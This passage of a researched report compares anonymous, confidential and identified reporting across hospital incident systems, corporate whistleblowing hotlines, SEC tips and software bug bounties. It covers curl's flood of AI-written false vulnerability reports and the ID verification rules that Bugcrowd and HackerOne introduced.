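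There is less evidence on reliability. In Seattle, reviewers decided that 90% of the anonymous reports described genuine errors, compared with 85% of the old incident reports. But they were judging only whether the event as described would count as an error. The reports named neither patients nor staff, so the reviewers could not check patient records to see whether the event had happened. *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* had the same problem. It used anonymous reports from anaesthetists and could not validate the causes they had ticked on the form. Corporate hotlines offer better evidence on whether anonymous reports are true, because companies investigate each tip.

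### Who leaves the name off, and who stays afraid

Nurses wrote 84% of the reports in the South Australian trial and doctors only 5%. In Colorado, where most of the practices were small and self-contained, physicians and other independent clinicians wrote about two-thirds of the reports whose author's role was known. They were also the most likely to report anonymously, leaving their names off 45% of the time, compared with 16% for nursing staff.

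A survey at a cancer centre in Saudi Arabia is evidence to the contrary. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* records which of 11 changes staff said would encourage them to report errors. Anonymous reporting ranked joint second among nurses, but last among physicians and among allied health workers. The physicians' first choice was education about the purpose of reporting. It would be rash to design a form assuming that one profession needs anonymity and another doesn't.

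*The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* reports a survey of trainee doctors about the meetings where doctors review cases that ended badly. About 37% of trainees in programmes with anonymous presentations had at least one of their cases submitted in the past year, compared with about 41% in programmes without them, a difference small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence about error reports, because the organisers may know whose case it is even when the presentation is anonymous.

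In *Exploration of Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting*, nurses said they had not reported their own medication errors because the reporting form, though confidential, had fields for their name, signature and contact details.

Staff may still be afraid to report errors when the form doesn't ask for their name. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons and surgical trainees, points out that an investigation can make it difficult to keep the reporter anonymous, which discourages staff from reporting people with authority over them. In an operating theatre, for example, the surgeon knows the few people who were present and may be able to guess who filed the report. Only 20% of the trainees thought that those in authority were open to patient safety concerns from staff.

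### Feedback and blame

*Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a system whose designers decided against anonymous reporting, partly because offering it may suggest to staff that reports lead to punishment. They made reports confidential instead and promised not to punish anyone over them. The paper also cites earlier work that recommended allowing anonymous reports and treated a high number of them as a sign that staff see the system as punitive, a warning that a clinic loses if it removes the option.

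*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of what else separates people who report from people who don't. It surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a hospital in Nanchong, China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, 69% had not formally reported any.

The researchers scored how well each nurse thought the reporting system worked, based on whether they knew how to use it, found it easy, got feedback and believed that reports prevented harm. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of having reported. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on barriers, including fear of blame and lack of time, had odds about a third lower. Nurses who had already reported something may rate the system differently because of how that went, so the survey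 can't show which came first. However, the link between the system score and reporting remained when the researchers dropped the question about feedback.

*Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* found that staff at a hospital in Ethiopia had roughly 70% lower odds of reporting often if they saw a lack of feedback, and roughly the same reduction if they feared a legal penalty. The margins of error were wide. Neither survey compared anonymous with named forms, so neither can prove that feedback matters more than anonymity. They do suggest that a hospital that changes only the name field leaves several other factors closely tied to reporting unchanged.

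Anonymity can also hinder feedback. Staff in Seattle had to give their names if they wanted to hear what happened to their reports.

Denmark has tried protecting reporters by law. When Graversen (2019) described the system, health professionals had a duty to report incidents. Employers, the safety authority and the courts could not punish them on the basis of a reported incident, and nobody could disclose the reporter's identity. (The government revised the duty to report in July 2023, according to sundhed.dk's *Lovgrundlag for utilsigtede hændelser*.) These protections may be necessary for honest reporting, but they weren't enough in Denmark. Staff still often ignored the duty, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). Hospitals recorded 42,797 incidents in 2016, and the number had been falling since 2013.

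### England's national system and the limits of counting

In England, anyone at a care provider can record a patient safety event anonymously, without opening an account, through a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. It replaced an older system that NHS England, which runs the health service there, shut down in June 2024. NHS England's *Record a patient safety event* states that the service does not require the identity of the reporter, the patient or the staff involved. Without an account, people can't save a draft, or review or update what they have sent.

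The rule suits the service because NHS England does not investigate individual incidents. Its clinical reviewers look for new or under-recognised risks, so they need many accounts of what went wrong more than they need any one reporter's telephone number. Telephoning reporters would also hardly be practical, since the service took in 829,300 records between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*. That is more than six times what NASA expects from aviation in a year.

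Staff who are anonymous to NHS England may not be anonymous to their employer. Most organisations submit records through local software, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*, and a hospital's own system may still ask who is reporting.

Totals like these depend on how many errors happen and on how many of them staff report, so a hospital with more reports isn't necessarily less safe. Suppose one hospital makes 1,000 errors a year and its staff report 5% of them, while another makes 500 and its staff report 20%. The second hospital makes half as many errors but files 100 reports to the first one's 50. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that regulators used data from England's older system to assess how safe hospitals were.

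The Seattle comparison has the same weakness, since it depends on the units having made errors at the same rate in 2003 as in the four years before. Researchers can check a count of harmful errors by reading patients' charts or watching staff at work. Near misses are harder to check, because charts may not mention them.

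## Corporate hotlines: how often anonymous tips prove true

Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of every publicly traded company to give employees an anonymous way to report suspected accounting fraud. Companies now receive complaints of every kind through these channels and investigate them, so their records show how often anonymous tips prove true. In the largest collection of hotline records, investigators at a typical organisation confirmed about a third of the anonymous reports and half of the named ones, although managers commonly believe that most anonymous tips are worthless.

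The figures come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and the software behind them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work. For most measures, it calculates a rate for each organisation and publishes the median, so a firm with 50 reports counts as much as one with 50,000.

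At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, gives 56% for its own clients. The NAVEX share was about 65% in 2009, fell to 50% in 2021 and has been between 54% and 56% since. Keating (2026), in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, says the recent level probably reflects workers' fear of retaliation. The spread of web forms could also be raising the share, because 71% of web reports are anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports.

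The anonymous share is much lower across all 2.37 million reports taken together, at about 28% when calculated from NAVEX's figures for 24 types of complaint. Some organisations with very large numbers of reports probably log many complaints that staff make in person, which nearly always include the reporter's name.

The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that investigators confirm at least in part. In 2025 the median was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones, and neither median has changed by more than a percentage point since 2023. The calculation leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which probably inflates the rate for anonymous reports. If a company dropped 20 of every 100 anonymous reports as too vague and confirmed 34% of the rest, it would have confirmed only 27 of the 100.

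Of every 100 reports investigated at an organisation that matches the medians, 55 would be anonymous and 45 named. About 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of the named ones would be confirmed. If the organisation refused anonymous reports, it would lose about 45% of its confirmed cases, minus any that people were willing to report again under their own names.

### Why the gap does not measure honesty

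People report some subjects anonymously more often than others, and the subjects differ in how easy they are to prove.

| Subject of the report, 2025 | Share anonymous | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
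| Incivility at work | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

Some allegations are easier to prove than others. An inventory check can confirm that a laptop is missing, but a discrimination claim often depends on why a manager made a decision, and the manager can usually offer another reason. Most people who report retaliation give their names, yet investigators confirm only 16% of retaliation complaints. It is unlikely that everyone whose complaint went unconfirmed was lying.

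If anonymous and named reports on the same subject were equally likely to be confirmed, weighting NAVEX's confirmation rates by subject would give about 49% for anonymous reports and 54% for named ones. The choice of subject might therefore account for about five points of the 16-point gap. This estimate is rough because it pools all organisations, while the 16-point gap is between two medians, and because two catch-all subjects make up almost half of the reports.

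Investigators confirm 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports, even though web reports are more often anonymous. They confirm 60% of reports that arrive in other ways, generally in person, and only 3% of those are anonymous. Managers may write up a conversation only after deciding that the complaint has merit, which would raise the confirmation rate for named reports even if the people making them were no more truthful. Customers, suppliers and other outsiders give their names more often than employees do, yet investigators confirm a smaller share of their reports (33% against 43%).

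Some of the remaining gap may arise because investigators look less hard into anonymous tips. James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation of financial misreporting by a company's executives, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). When the allegation was anonymous, the members found it less credible and put less money and effort into investigating it than when an identical one was signed. They were also less willing to believe an allegation that threatened their own reputations. Investigators seldom confirm tips they barely look into, so distrust can partly explain a low confirmation rate.

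Managers' judgement also affects the figures in unexpected ways. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million internal reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand accounts than firsthand ones.

People may still lie more when nobody can trace them. NAVEX sorts outcomes into substantiated, unsubstantiated and insufficient information, and puts malicious inventions in the same category as honest mistakes. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many reporters, anonymous or named, are lying.

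### Asking questions of someone without a name

Many hotline systems let an investigator exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. When an employee submits a web form, the system gives her a case number, and she receives or chooses a passcode. The investigator posts questions to the case file, and she logs in with the number and passcode to read them, type answers or attach documents. They can keep exchanging messages for as long as the case is open. Someone who reported by telephone can call back and give the case number.

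The passcode also lets the investigator know that the same person is answering each time. The case number works like a screen name, but it lasts for only one case, so the employee can't build up a track record under it. She also has to remember to come back, because the system can't alert her unless she has left an address.

Most anonymous reporters never return to their case after filing it. In 2025, reporters returned at least once in 31% of anonymous cases at the median organisation, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. These figures, from NAVEX, include people who logged in only to see whether the case had closed, so fewer than 31% may have answered a question. In the Colorado study of doctors' practices, interviewers had names and telephone numbers and completed 84% of the follow-ups they attempted. The measures differ, since many hotline investigators may have had nothing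 to ask, but the gap is large.

An unsigned report seems more believable when the reporter answers the investigator's questions. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, showed 301 people a simulated exchange between an investigator and an employee. The participants were recruited through professional bodies for compliance staff, accountants and auditors. The employee said the chief executive had asked for backdated invoices so the company could count about $2 million of 2015 revenue in 2014. Participants saw different versions of the exchange, which varied in whether the employee was named or anonymous, whether they gave all the details or half of them at first, and how they responded to the investigator's questions. Participants then rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

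| What the employee did | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all the details, then went silent | 73 | 78 |
| Gave all the details, then replied that there was nothing to add | 79 | 78 |
| Gave half, then went silent | 65 | 81 |
| Gave half, then declined to add more | 72 | 77 |
| Gave half, then supplied the rest | 74 | 81 |

The anonymous versions scored about 6.5 points lower on average. (Young's text puts the difference at more than 32 points, but that is the sum of the differences in all five rows.) The anonymous employee lost points for staying silent after giving half the details, but the named employee who did the same did not. When the anonymous employee supplied the rest on request, the score recovered by nine points.

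Young concludes that an anonymous reporter who answers questions can be as credible as a named one who sends a single message. But the experiment had only about 30 people in each group, too few to establish that, because it could easily miss a real difference of several points. It also measured whether professionals believed a report, not whether they would have found the truth.

Young's participants would have spent about $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on the investigation whether or not the employee gave a name. That conflicts with Hunton and Rose's result, possibly because Young's participants were playing outside consultants, who had no reputation at stake in the company.

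No messaging system can remove the clues in the allegation itself. In this scenario, the chief executive knows which accountant he asked to backdate the invoices, so once an investigator puts the allegation to him, there may be only one possible source. Follow-up questions increase the risk of identification, because the details that help an investigator check a story are often known to only a few people. Technical traces are easier to deal with. Young proposes routing reports through Tor, a network that conceals a user's internet address, and stripping hidden data from attached files.

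### Report volume, fines and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more reports later faced fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, which suggests that the reports were not mostly noise.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same two researchers, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher than another's had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier hotline use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

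This is good evidence against treating heavy hotline use as a sign of a troubled company, but weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between firms, but a well-run company may both encourage reports and stay out of court for reasons their controls did not capture. They obtained the data from NAVEX and could not read the text of the reports. The result also concerns the total number of reports, so it can't show whether the anonymous ones contributed.

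Stubben and Welch take the worry about noise seriously. An employee who expects to be dismissed might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection as a whistleblower. But to get that protection, she would normally want her employer to know that the complaint was hers.

### The SEC: anonymous until the award

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, pays for tips. If a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the tipster can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC accepts anonymous tips on terms that a company hotline could not easily copy.

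An anonymous tipster must have a lawyer to be eligible for an SEC award. She fills in the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps the signed original and submits the information without her name. She must agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects her of deliberately lying. Otherwise the SEC doesn't have to learn who she is until it is ready to pay her. Her tip then becomes confidential rather than anonymous, because the SEC knows her name but does not tell the public.

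The lawyer therefore does three things that usually require the recipient to know the tipster's name: he passes on questions, gives the tipster a reason to tell the truth, and makes payment possible. A lawyer whose fee depends on an award also has a reason to turn away weak cases. But many people with a useful tip can't find a lawyer to take it, and the arrangement suits cases with large penalties better than a safety problem that hasn't cost anyone money.

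The money also leads people to give up anonymity early, because helping with an investigation can increase an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes joint whistleblowers who met with the agency's staff many times and shared about $12 million.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. If staff needed 15 minutes to dismiss each of the pair's tips, the 2025 tips alone would have taken about 3,000 hours. Asking for a name would probably not have stopped the pair, since the SEC could already attribute the tips to them. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal year 2025.

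SEC whistleblower awards have fallen sharply. The SEC paid over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. By August, the year's total was running slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was at a historic low, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026). A single large case can change a year's total, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the tips got worse. The annual reports don't separate anonymous tips from signed ones, so they can't be used to compare how often each kind proves true.

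### People who are wrongly accused

People who are accused can lose their jobs. According to NAVEX, about 42% of the reports about misuse of company assets that investigators confirmed in 2025 ended with somebody leaving the company. The median case took 28 days to close, so even an unconfirmed accusation can leave someone under suspicion for weeks.

The philosophical objection to anonymous tips, which Young traces to work by Elliston in 1982, is that a person accused of wrongdoing should be able to confront the accuser. If the accused doesn't know who reported her, she can't point out that the accuser wants her job or was abroad at the time.

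But a confidential report doesn't help the accused confront her accuser any more than an anonymous one does. It protects her because the investigator can look into the accuser's motives and the accuser risks punishment for lying. Anonymous tipsters to the SEC also run that risk, because their lawyers hold a signed form, but an anonymous tip to an ordinary company hotline gives the accused neither protection.

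The usual safeguard is to treat an unsigned tip only as a reason to look for evidence. Investigators check records or find a second witness before they discipline anyone, tell as few people as possible who the accused is, and let the accused answer the allegation. The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive, which requires many employers to run internal reporting channels, gives accused people the presumption of innocence, a right to be heard and access to their file. It also requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods, though these do little to deter reporters who can't be identified.

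How well such rules work depends on the people who apply them. Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote the international standard for whistleblowing management systems, finds in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures* (2026) that organisations are generally not good at managing their channels.

The safeguards work well for a claim like the one about backdated invoices, because an investigator can ask the customers when they ordered and received the goods, without relying on the tipster. They work badly for a claim that a manager humiliated someone in a meeting of three people, because the manager can't answer it without knowing which meeting, and once she knows, she can work out who complained.

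## Bug bounties: from screen names to government ID

Software bug reports rarely involve accusations of misconduct, and the company that receives one can usually check it by running the code. Companies have therefore paid strangers for such reports for years while knowing them only by screen name. Many run these bug bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host the reporting form and do the first checks. In 2026, after AI tools had made false reports almost effortless to write, both platforms began to require government ID from anyone who reports to a paid programme. The platform now learns the reporter's legal name, but the company and the public may still see only a screen name. It is hard to tell how many false reports the ID checks have prevented, because the platforms introduced several other measures in the same months.

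### Accounts without names

Under the old rules, a researcher opened an account, picked a screen name and submitted a description of the flaw with steps to reproduce it. If the steps worked and nobody had reported the flaw before, the company paid. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* encourage people who prefer to stay anonymous to submit under a pseudonym.

Platforms first checked a researcher's legal identity only when they had to pay a bounty, because financial rules require them to know whom they pay. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* notes that ID checks for payment long predate the new rule. The platform therefore knew who a successful researcher was, while the company receiving the reports knew only a pseudonym. Someone whose reports were all worthless was never paid, so nobody learned who they were.

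The platforms relied on reputation instead of names. HackerOne's Signal score averages the outcomes of a researcher's past reports, so valid reports raise it and spam lowers it. A company can refuse reports from accounts below a chosen score, which gives researchers a reason to protect their scores.

The reputation system did little to restrain anyone without a good score, because they could escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. People could open as many HackerOne or Bugcrowd accounts as they liked, according to an article from about 2020 in the security magazine CSO (reproduced on dotat.at). The article's author had two HackerOne accounts and had forgotten about one of them.

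### curl: a flood of false reports

This weakness mattered less when a plausible report took hours to write. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its bounty paid from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one in six reports used to describe a real security flaw. By early 2026, one in 20 or 30 did.

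A May 2025 report described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) counted about 5% of that year's reports up to early July as genuine and about 20% as "AI slop". The obvious slop can't account for most of the decline, because the genuine share would have been only a little over 6% without it. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", bad reports that he could not attribute to an AI, though he often suspected one. The team received 12 reports through HackerOne in the week before Christmas and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December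 20, 2025*.

The team first required reporters to state on the form whether AI had helped them. Brockmeier reports that the admissions stopped after three or four honest answers. Admitting to AI help invited suspicion, and the team had no way to check whether a denial was true.

Stenberg then banned people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned person could return under a new account the next day. Someone who is banned loses only the old account, and an account that had sent only one false report was worth nothing. He also tried public shaming, which reduced the problem somewhat but did not stop the reports. Ridicule probably works best on people who use their own names or a screen name they care about.

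Finally, curl announced in late January 2026 that it would stop paying bounties, and the program closed on 1 February. Stenberg suspected that the money explained much of the flood of reports, because reporters faced little or no penalty for being wrong. HackerOne's figures fit this explanation poorly. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while those to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. An audience member at Stenberg's talk also said that such reports had risen 600% at a project that had never paid a bounty.

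### What happened after curl stopped paying

Reports fell in the first two weeks, although some slop still arrived. Curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the same day, so Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, could not say which change caused the drop. Some people may not have found the new address.

GitHub was a poor fit. The team could not publish reports marked as invalid, label slop to count it, or write notes hidden from the reporter. Email would have been worse, because it offered no reputation system beyond a list of banned people. curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying bounties. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) also asked for extra conditions on who may report, such as rate limits and a minimum account age. He suspected that projects would eventually need to tell each other how reporters had behaved.

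Reports were again arriving in large numbers, but they were now good. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report showed signs of AI use.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | less than half the 2025 rate | about one in six |
| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
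| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In mid-2025 the team had to read about 20 reports to find one vulnerability. By April 2026 it had to read six or seven, and many of the others described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

The end of the bounty may have driven away people guessing for money. Better AI tools probably contributed too, since maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. In any case, curl's reports recovered before HackerOne required anyone to show ID.

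The improvement brought a different problem, a heavier workload. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on the reports and said his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. A true report takes longer to handle than an obviously false one because someone has to write a fix, trace when the flaw appeared and publish a warning.

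In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports stayed infrequent in the first half of August, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, mentions banning one researcher whom an AI had apparently misled. By autumn the team was overloaded again. Since 26 October it has kept only serious flaws private and asked people to report low- and medium-severity ones publicly on GitHub, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them.

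In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to challenge the team's verdicts on these public reports. He has also written that many reporters use pseudonyms and that the team doesn't know their age, experience, employer or country. He says "none of those things matter" because the team cares whether the problem is real and how serious it is.

A batch of reports from a fully identified sender supports him, because knowing the sender told curl's team little about whether any particular report was right. In November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an automated scan that the project had signed up for. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%, below the year's average for all reporters. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the percentages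 aren't fully comparable. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The same scanner had also found curl's most serious flaw in years, which an Anthropic employee reported in September.

### Bugcrowd: ID after ten invalid reports, then before the first

Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, received a similar surge of reports in March 2026, and its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Most of the reports were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

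Bugcrowd traced the reports to beginners who passed on whatever an AI agent produced, automated systems that submitted in bulk, and security firms that appeared to be training their own AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from several accounts and used the verdicts of Bugcrowd's staff, including rejections, as free data for teaching their systems which findings were valid.

Bugcrowd responded by linking ID checks to bad behaviour. An account that had sent ten invalid reports could not send more until its owner proved that an individual researcher ran it. Ten invalid reports in a row led to a review, and possibly a 30-day suspension if the reports were unchecked AI output. Bugcrowd permanently banned accounts used to farm its verdicts or send reports in bulk, and would consider reinstating one only after an appeal and an ID check.

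A threshold of ten invalid reports per account is easy to evade when accounts are free. Someone with 30 accounts could send nine from each, 270 in all, without having to show ID, unless Bugcrowd noticed that the accounts were connected. In May, Bugcrowd said that low-quality reports were coming from new or rotating accounts, and that people were using multiple accounts to get around its penalties. It gave no figure for how many of the low-quality reports came from these people.

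Bugcrowd therefore moved the ID check to the start. Since May 2026, everyone has had to prove who they are before reporting to a managed bounty, where Bugcrowd's staff check the reports for the client. The rule covers both existing and new accounts. Bugcrowd said it wanted "accountability, not anonymity at scale", and acknowledged that this was a shift from how bounty platforms had always worked.

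The researcher photographs her face with a webcam and uploads a passport, identity card or driving licence to Jumio, a contractor. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, the system automatically blocks a document already used for another account, including a banned one. This makes bans last, because a banned person needs somebody else's passport to come back.

### HackerOne's rule and who learns the name

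HackerOne introduced its own rule between July and September 2026. According to Cyber Security News, the company said it wanted to cut low-quality submissions, check valid ones faster and keep researchers' reputations attached to verified people.

| | Bugcrowd | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rule | May 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| Needs ID | managed bounties, except on-demand ones | bug bounties |
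| Open without ID | unpaid disclosure programmes | unpaid disclosure programmes |
| Contractor | Jumio | Veriff |
| Frequency | once | every year |
| Second accounts | blocks a document tied to another account | allows one verified profile per person |

Unpaid programmes, which platforms call vulnerability disclosure programmes, accept reports of flaws without offering a reward. Leaving them open makes sense if most bad reporters are after money. But firms that want verdicts on their reports to train AI systems may get them from unpaid programmes too. Bugcrowd also requires every reporter, paid or not, to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions.

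HackerOne's *ID Verification* says that HackerOne handles the check and that the companies receiving reports cannot see a researcher's verification status, although her profile carries a green badge. She can also hide her real email address behind a forwarding alias. Suppose she reports a flaw in a bank's app under the name "nightjar". Veriff and HackerOne know her legal name, but the bank knows her only as nightjar, as does the public if the bank publishes the report and credits her.

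In the terms used for other channels, her report is confidential towards HackerOne and pseudonymous towards the bank. The rule changed only what HackerOne knows about her and when. Researchers who had been paid before had already shown ID, so they give up little more privacy. The people newly asked for ID are those who had never collected a bounty, including spammers, beginners and anyone who wanted to report a flaw without taking the money.

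### Did the ID checks work?

Tony Lee, who runs operations at HackerOne, published the most detailed figures in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026). Lee reports that the third quarter of 2026, when the rule took effect, was the busiest on record, with submissions up 130% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Submissions in October were just below September's peak.

The rule did not shrink the total number of reports, but that doesn't show it failed. The figures appear to cover the whole platform, including the unpaid programmes that the rule exempts. AI tools were also spreading quickly, and reports might have grown even faster without the rule. Lee writes that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but gives no number.

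HackerOne also began checking reports faster. In October, it moved about 2.4 times as many reports through triage as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Automation could account for this without the ID rule. In the same quarter, HackerOne expanded its use of AI agents that close clear spam, duplicates and reports outside a programme's rules, and it continued to add staff. The agents now handle close to half of all reports. If they take half and volume is 2.3 times last year's, human analysts have only about 15% more reports than a year ago.

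HackerOne had also tightened its conduct rules and encouraged companies to set minimum scores between April and June. Bugcrowd introduced its ID rule along with limits on how many reports weak accounts may send. Both platforms made more than one change at a time, as did most of the hospitals that introduced anonymous forms.

HackerOne's payments to researchers suggest that the rule did not drive away the people who find real flaws. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, quotes chief executive Kara Sprague as saying that payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and that growth accelerated in the third quarter. But most people who earn bounties had already shown ID, and a researcher who had never earned one would barely affect the total if she gave up at the new check.

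HackerOne could get closer to an answer by comparing the share of valid reports in paid and unpaid programmes before and after the rule. The unpaid programmes would be a control group, like the ten unchanged hospital units in South Australia. The comparison could still mislead if people who refused to show ID moved to unpaid programmes, because that would make the paid ones look better and the unpaid ones worse.

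Requiring ID also has limits. Having to give a name deters someone who knows that a report is false, but many people who file bad reports believe what their AI has told them. Ross McKerchar, the head of security at Sophos, told the Financial Times that even seasoned researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents", according to Computing. ID can't deter an honest mistake, though it can stop the same person from making it under ten accounts. A security firm with 20 employees could also verify 20 accounts with genuine documents. HackerOne threatens to permanently ban anyone who gets another person to complete the check, but an employee who verifies her own account and then lets her firm's software use it would be harder to catch.

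### Deposits, limits and track records

Other measures make false reports costly or slow without requiring a name. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed that every reporter pay $10 and get $20 back if the project accepts the bug as real. Reporters would need to have half their reports accepted to break even.

That is a demanding standard. If only confirmed vulnerabilities counted, a typical reporter to curl in April 2026, with a 15% chance of success, would lose $7 per report on average. Yet the team considered those reports high quality. If ordinary bugs counted as well, more than half of the reports might qualify, since about 43% of the year's reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The typical reporter would then make a small gain on average.

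A deposit also has to be large enough, relative to the reward, to deter guessing. Suppose curl had kept its $500 minimum reward and added a $10 deposit, refundable for valid reports. Someone with a one-in-20 chance of being right would have won $25 and lost $9.50 per report on average, so guessing would still have paid. The deposit would have deterred only people whose chance was below about 2%. A deposit of about $27 would have deterred the one-in-20 guesser, but a student in a poor country might not be able to risk that much on a report she believes in. The reader also joked that the fees from false reports might make the project rich, but a project that keeps the money has a reason to reject reports.

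Limiting the number of reports delays honest researchers but doesn't require them to pay. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* allows a new account one report awaiting review at a time and at most six reports a week. These limits last at least seven days and end once more than half of the account's reports have proved accurate. Established accounts that fall below 50% accuracy over 90 days are also limited to six a week. Someone who has found five serious flaws may have to wait for staff to review the first before reporting the others, which is a real drawback if attackers could find them in the meantime.

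Such limits work only if the number of accounts per person is also limited. With 30 free accounts, one person could send up to 180 reports a week under the rule of six. If every account needs its own passport, that person can send six. This is probably the strongest argument for ID. It also means that the ID check and the sending limit may have a combined effect that studying either one alone would miss.

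Scores let a project select researchers by their record instead of their identity documents. GitHub (2026) now sets a minimum Signal score for its public bounty, which runs on HackerOne, but allows newcomers up to four reports to establish one. Since 27 July it has also paid unproven researchers much less. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in a permanent invitation-only one. A researcher qualifies for the invitation-only programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. In principle she could do all this as nightjar, although HackerOne now requires her legal name first.

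Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a harsher version. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, set a minimum Signal of 1.0 after it received more poor reports over the winter holidays than its team could handle. From 19 February, newcomers without a score could no longer report through HackerOne. They could still contact the team on Slack, a chat service, but had to ask for its attention before showing what they had found.

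Automated triage requires nothing extra from the reporter. It is also meant to reduce the time staff spend on invalid reports, which was the biggest problem in the invented example of two reporting channels. But an agent may close a valid report because the reporter explained it badly. HackerOne says its agents match or beat human analysts on the simple cases they handle. A person reviews an automatically closed report if the researcher comments on it, but a beginner who doesn't know this may take the first answer as final.

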